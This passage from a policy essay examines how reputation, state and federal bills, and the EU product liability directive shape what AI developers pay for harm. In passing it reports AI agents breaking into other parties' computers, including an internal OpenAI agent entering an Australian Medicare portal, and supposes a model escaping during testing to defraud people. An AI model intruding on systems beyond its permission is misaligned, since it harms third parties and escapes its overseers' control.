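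Fraud has a very different effect. In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), Karpoff and Lott examined 132 cases, including frauds against customers, investors and the government. Fines and other legal costs accounted for less than a tenth of the fall in the companies' value. Most of the rest seems to have come from damage to their reputations, because people who had dealt with the company, or might have, now expected it to cheat them.

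The closest test of whether reputational damage depends on who was harmed comes from Britain. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties announced by UK financial regulators. Reputational losses were on average almost nine times as large as the fines, but companies suffered them only when they had wronged their own customers or investors, not when they had harmed third parties.

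Product recalls fit the pattern less well, even though the people at risk are customers. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) that shareholders of drug and car makers lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of such losses. Many recalls concern small defects, and a recall can reassure buyers that the company fixes its mistakes.

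This research supports the claim that companies suffer more reputational damage for harming customers than for harming outsiders, though the method has limits. Any error in estimating future legal costs becomes an error in the estimate of reputational loss. A company that stops cheating may also lose value because it gives up the profits from cheating. Nobody can apply the method directly to the 2026 breaches, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when they disclosed them. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, researchers will be able to measure how its next incident affects their price.

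The evidence from 2026 is thin but fits the same pattern. The complaints that thezvi gives as reasons for Anthropic's slow quarter all concern customers' own interests, such as the quality of their results and what happens to their data, and he does not list the break-ins. Governments and advocacy groups did respond to the break-ins, with a lawsuit and plans for new laws. In the pollution cases, too, the pressure came mostly from legal penalties.

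Reputation could matter more for AI developers than for polluting factories. Buyers learn little about the quality of a factory's chemicals from a spill, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers might do the same to a customer's. Even buyers who care only about themselves therefore have a reason to respond when an agent harms third parties. That reason is stronger the more closely the agent resembles the one they use. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a customer could reasonably decide that the product it was buying was safer.

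Even a small reputational effect would be expensive for a company this size. A 1% fall in value, at the low end of what Karpoff and his colleagues found for pollution, would take $15 billion off a company worth $1.5 trillion. In their study, though, a fall of that size mostly reflected legal penalties, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far escaped.

### A reputation that rivals share

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own mistakes or someone else's could damage its reputation. It says a serious incident at any leading developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company also notes that competitors may not adopt safety measures like its own, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*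 reports. Anthropic could therefore pay for precautions and still be harmed by a careless rival's accident.

Like the prospectus's warning about insurance, this is weak evidence on its own. Three Mile Island is better evidence because it hurt the whole nuclear industry. The breaches had a similar but milder effect on the AI industry. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia responded with plans for a regulator that would supervise every AI developer.

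The incentive to cut testing depends heavily on whether the damage is shared. In the invented example from the first section, a developer gains 17 by cutting its testing. Suppose the cut also adds a 10% chance of a breach that would cost 240 in lost business, not counting any legal damages.

| Who loses the business | Expected loss to the careless developer | Its profit from the cut | Expected loss to its two rivals |
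|---|---|---|---|
| The careless developer alone | 24 | −7 | 0 |
| All three developers equally | 8 | 9 | 16 |

If customers blame only the developer responsible, it keeps testing. If they lose confidence in the whole industry, the same total loss of business no longer deters the developer from skipping tests, because its two rivals bear two-thirds of the loss. A shared loss also leaves the race as close as before, since all three companies shrink together, and the developer keeps the advantage it gained by moving faster.

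Rivals would then have good reason to stop the cut, as they would under Friedman's plan for sharing liability. In this example, they would jointly pay up to 16 to prevent it, more than the 9 the careless developer expects to make from it.

If buyers could tell the developers apart, less of the damage from a breach might spread to other developers. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, so it may have more to lose from a breach than a rival that never made such claims. It also earns a large part of its revenue from a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX. Customers that large can afford to investigate a breach and demand changes, and losing even one would noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue. But both companies also develop AI that competes with Anthropic's, so they might leave after a breach for reasons that have little to do with safety.

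Anthropic says that even isolated misbehaviour by its models could damage its reputation "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm". Reputation could therefore influence developers where courts have little effect. American courts are unlikely to adopt the punitive damages Weil proposes soon, but customers could react to a small accident that reveals a larger danger, and they wouldn't need to estimate the risk or prove a loss. How strongly they reacted would depend on how much attention the incident received, though, and a developer can reduce attention by disclosing less as well as by testing more.

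## Legislatures: laws that raise or lower the price of harm

A legislature can require a developer to report incidents it might otherwise keep quiet to protect its reputation, and can set what the developer owes victims. Since 2024, American states, Congress and the European Union have considered laws that would raise or lower that amount, but most of the American laws that have passed leave it unchanged. They fine developers for failing to publish safety plans or report incidents, while ordinary tort law still determines what victims receive.

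### California: from a duty of care to optional audits

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made carelessness more expensive. It would have required developers of models trained with more than $100 million of computing power to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. If a developer broke the rules and someone was hurt, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of that computing power, or 30% for a later violation. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. Victims could still have sued for compensation under existing law.

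OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The following year, the original version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 took the opposite approach. It would have let private bodies certify AI systems and protected companies from lawsuits over certified systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks how the bill changed before it became law.

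| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification in court | What a certified but careless developer could owe for $100 million of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Nothing |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise | $100 million |
| Final law, September 2026 | No protection, though an audit can count as evidence | $100 million |

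*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, gives an example of what the bill's first version would have allowed. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious faults, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the software's developer. The staff also warn that companies would have had a reason not to look for dangers, because they would have lost their immunity only for intentional misconduct.

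The presumption in the second version would have changed less than it seems to, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, and contrary evidence would have overcome the presumption.

Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. A developer may pay its verifier, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a careless developer with a clean audit can still owe full damages.

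The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself. Dean Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal for private governance. In 2025, technology trade groups and lawyers who represent injured consumers opposed the bill. By July 2026, when the bill no longer offered any protection from lawsuits, several AI safety groups supported it but the trade groups still did not, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). BSA, which represents software companies, argued that California risked departing from international standards.

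California has raised the price of some harms in narrower laws. SB 243 lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they are injured because a companion chatbot's operator broke the law's safety rules. AB 316 stops developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously. But SB 53, the state's main law on the most advanced models, lets the attorney general seek no more than $1 million for each violation of its rules on safety plans and reporting. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, sets limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed allowed ten times as much.

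### Three bills in Illinois

Illinois considered laws that would have changed liability in opposite directions, and passed one that hardly changes it.

| Bill | Status | What it means for a developer that causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | Fines for breaking safety and reporting rules, but no new right for victims to sue |
| SB 3444 | Proposed, and back with the Senate's Assignments Committee since 22 May 2026 | No damages for some very large harms, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
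| SB 3261 | Proposed | Damages if a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress |

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said that without such laws a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reports. The law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it exempts small firms. However, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that it creates no private right of action, so a victim can't sue a developer simply for breaking it.

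SB 3444 would have changed developers' liability much more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, covers harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, published a report on its tests, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

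This creates a strange threshold at which one more death ends the developer's liability. Suppose a developer's carelessness helps someone make a chemical weapon. At $10 million a life, the developer could owe $990 million if the weapon kills 99 people, but nothing if it kills 100. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, nuclear operators still pay up to the cap after the worst accidents.

SB 3444 would matter most to a developer rich enough to pay for the harm it causes. In the invented example from the first section, cutting safety testing brings in 17 and adds an expected 50 in public harm. A developer that could pay in full would lose 33 by making the cut. If the bill applied to the harm and a court found the cut careless but not reckless, the same developer would gain 17.

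OpenAI backed SB 3444, a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits (Tolomia, 2026, citing Wired). A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to EU safety rules or letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had asked California's governor to accept a very similar arrangement in 2025. Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so lenient.

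### Strict liability and federal bills

Rhode Island's S 358, which was introduced in 2025 but did not pass that year, comes close to part of what Weil proposes. It would make a developer strictly liable when its model injures someone other than the user. This would apply if the model did something that would be a tort had a person done it, and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen what the model did.

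US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, which state courts have not settled, and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its system, and it would remain liable for recklessness. The professional would still be responsible for the advice, so the bill would move part of the cost of a mistake from the developer to its customer.

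Congress could also override the states. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to the Financial Times, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A ban on state rules written specifically for AI could end SB 53's fines, but it would change what victims can collect only if it also displaced ordinary tort law, including negligence claims.

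### Europe keeps the stricter of two laws

The European Commission proposed two changes to liability law in September 2022, and only one became law. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue companies that were at fault. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that this caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

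The revised Product Liability Directive is now law, and EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they took reasonable care. Victims do not have to be customers, and they can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. Countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability.

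The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the product's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The court must then presume that it is so, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This could matter in cases like those against OpenAI, where families have to explain how a chatbot's design affected someone over several months.

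Still, the directive is less strict than liability for all harm. A victim must usually show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In most countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose system fails in a new way might use that defence, and such failures are among those that worry Weil most. Businesses can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

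### The case for protecting developers

Ball objects to leaving these questions to the courts. If legislatures do nothing, he argues, judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI will write the first real safety standards, and what those standards cover will depend on the facts of whichever cases reach them. Most tort cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so few produce a precedent for other courts to follow. Juries have also awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back far more than a month in its competition with China.

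He points to the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford or even find insurance because of uncertainty about liability. The tort system is also an expensive way to help victims, who receive about half of the money courts award, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

A developer that fears lawsuits may also design its products defensively, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a developer that avoids useful questions about medicines. Small firms have less revenue to pay for a legal defence. But Ball also warns that lawyers tend to pursue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, the victim's easiest target would be Anthropic.

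Ball's certificates would protect developers only when other people misuse their models. He argues that phone companies don't pay for frauds committed over their lines, and electricity companies don't pay for crimes committed with their power. AI could become as basic to the economy, he says, and no company could afford to pay for all the harm people do with it. He accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes during testing and starts defrauding people.

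A developer would have to pass an audit against published standards each year to keep its certificate. It would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball's plan is therefore narrower than the first version of SB 813, which protected even grossly negligent companies, including those that merely used a certified system. It is also more demanding than SB 3444, under which a developer could qualify without an outside audit.

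Opponents of SB 813 reply that courts can already take good standards into account. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company that meets a demanding standard can cite that to show it took reasonable care, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because a standard turns out to be weak. The final law follows this approach. A coalition of consumer and children's groups warned that a protected developer under competitive pressure could "recklessly cut corners" and rush a product to market.

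Weil has a different answer to Ball's worry about inexpert juries. Under strict liability, a jury decides only whether the system caused the harm and how much to award, not what reasonable care means for a new technology. That removes one of the hardest technical questions, although the punitive damages Weil proposes would add another.

The comparison with phone companies is weaker than Ball suggests. A phone company carries a fraudster's words, but an AI system may write them, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also notes that many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their example supports protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for stricter rules than SB 3444 would have imposed.

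### What happened when liability changed elsewhere

Economists have studied both sides' predictions in other industries. American companies made more than 17,000 small aircraft a year in the late 1970s but fewer than 1,000 a year by 1994, and many manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Congress responded with a law that generally prevents people from suing the manufacturer over an accident if the small aircraft involved is at least 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engine aircraft in 1986, started again.

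In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to test how the law affected safety. They compared accidents before and after aircraft passed that age, when the manufacturer's liability ended. Accidents became less likely after the limit. Owners and pilots also behaved more cautiously, apparently because they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

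This is good evidence that protecting a manufacturer can make its customers more careful. A business that deploys AI might likewise supervise it more closely if it couldn't shift liability to the developer. But people on the ground can do little to prevent a plane crash, and the victims of an AI catastrophe could do just as little to prevent it. The study also provides little evidence about how carefully manufacturers design new aircraft, because an exemption that begins 18 years later hardly affects a design decision made today.

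The effect of liability on innovation seems to depend on how heavy the liability is. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers facing different product liability costs. At low and moderate costs, manufacturers with greater liability did more research and introduced more new products, perhaps because they were redesigning their products to be safer. At the average cost, liability was associated with a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. Industries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a study of a sudden change in the law.

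If AI follows the same pattern, the largest developers are probably still at the low end of liability, since the chatbot lawsuits look small next to their revenue. Damages for a catastrophe could push them to the high end, where research falls. Less research would be a clear loss for a product with no dangerous race, but in Gan's model slower research is also what reduces the risk most.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a much more harmful effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, the implant maker Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to companies that made permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by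 about a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' patenting of such materials did not change significantly.

An AI developer whose model runs inside a hospital's software is in a position similar to DuPont's. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, so leaving that market was easy. An AI developer facing lawsuits over medical advice could also withdraw from medicine and keep racing to build a better general model. Liability for particular uses may therefore deprive patients of useful products without slowing the race. Congress dealt with the implant problem in 1998 by protecting suppliers whose materials met the agreed specifications and who had not made the implants themselves. Such narrow protection is much easier to defend than protection that covers any catastrophe a careless developer causes.

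### Can foreign rivals escape?

Developers' frequent objection that strict laws would only help foreign competitors is least convincing when those competitors sell to local customers. If a Chinese company's AI system injures a customer in California, the customer can usually sue there, just as they could sue an American company. An American developer also gains little by moving its headquarters if it keeps selling in the same place.

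Winning a case against a foreign company is easier than collecting the money. If the company has few assets in the United States, the victim may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty obliges the court to do so. Suppose the developer in the invented example were foreign and had only 100 in assets that a local court could reach. By cutting its testing, it would gain 17 and expect to lose 1, for a profit of 16. An American competitor with 1,000 in assets would make only 7, so the same law would give the foreign company more reason to cut safety.

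A government could close this gap by making every seller post a bond or buy insurance before entering the market. In the example, 1,700 would remove the profit. The AI LEAD Act takes a smaller step by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. That makes it easier to start a lawsuit but does not guarantee payment. The EU's directive goes further by letting a victim claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative if the manufacturer is abroad. But a company that sells access to its model directly over the internet may have no importer.

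The law is less settled when a foreign developer supplies only part of the product. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can hold the company responsible, but it is unclear whether the American developer would owe anything.

Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a biological weapon. Ball worries that courts would go further and treat almost any such release as careless, because keeping the model private would always have been safer. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial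 activity, which protects volunteers but may leave victims with nobody to claim from. Weil also notes that developers may be unable to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, however much they would owe for the harm, so he suggests government help with security.

As in America, product liability in Europe may not cover research that a developer never sells. The directive covers only products that have been put on the market or into service, and it isn't clear that this includes a model a developer uses only for its own research. Negligence law still applies if such a model breaks into someone's computer, as OpenAI's internal agent did in Australia. But a developer could gain a decisive lead through internal research before it hurt anyone or sold anything. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models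 internally, but the maximum fine for leaving out something serious is $1 million.
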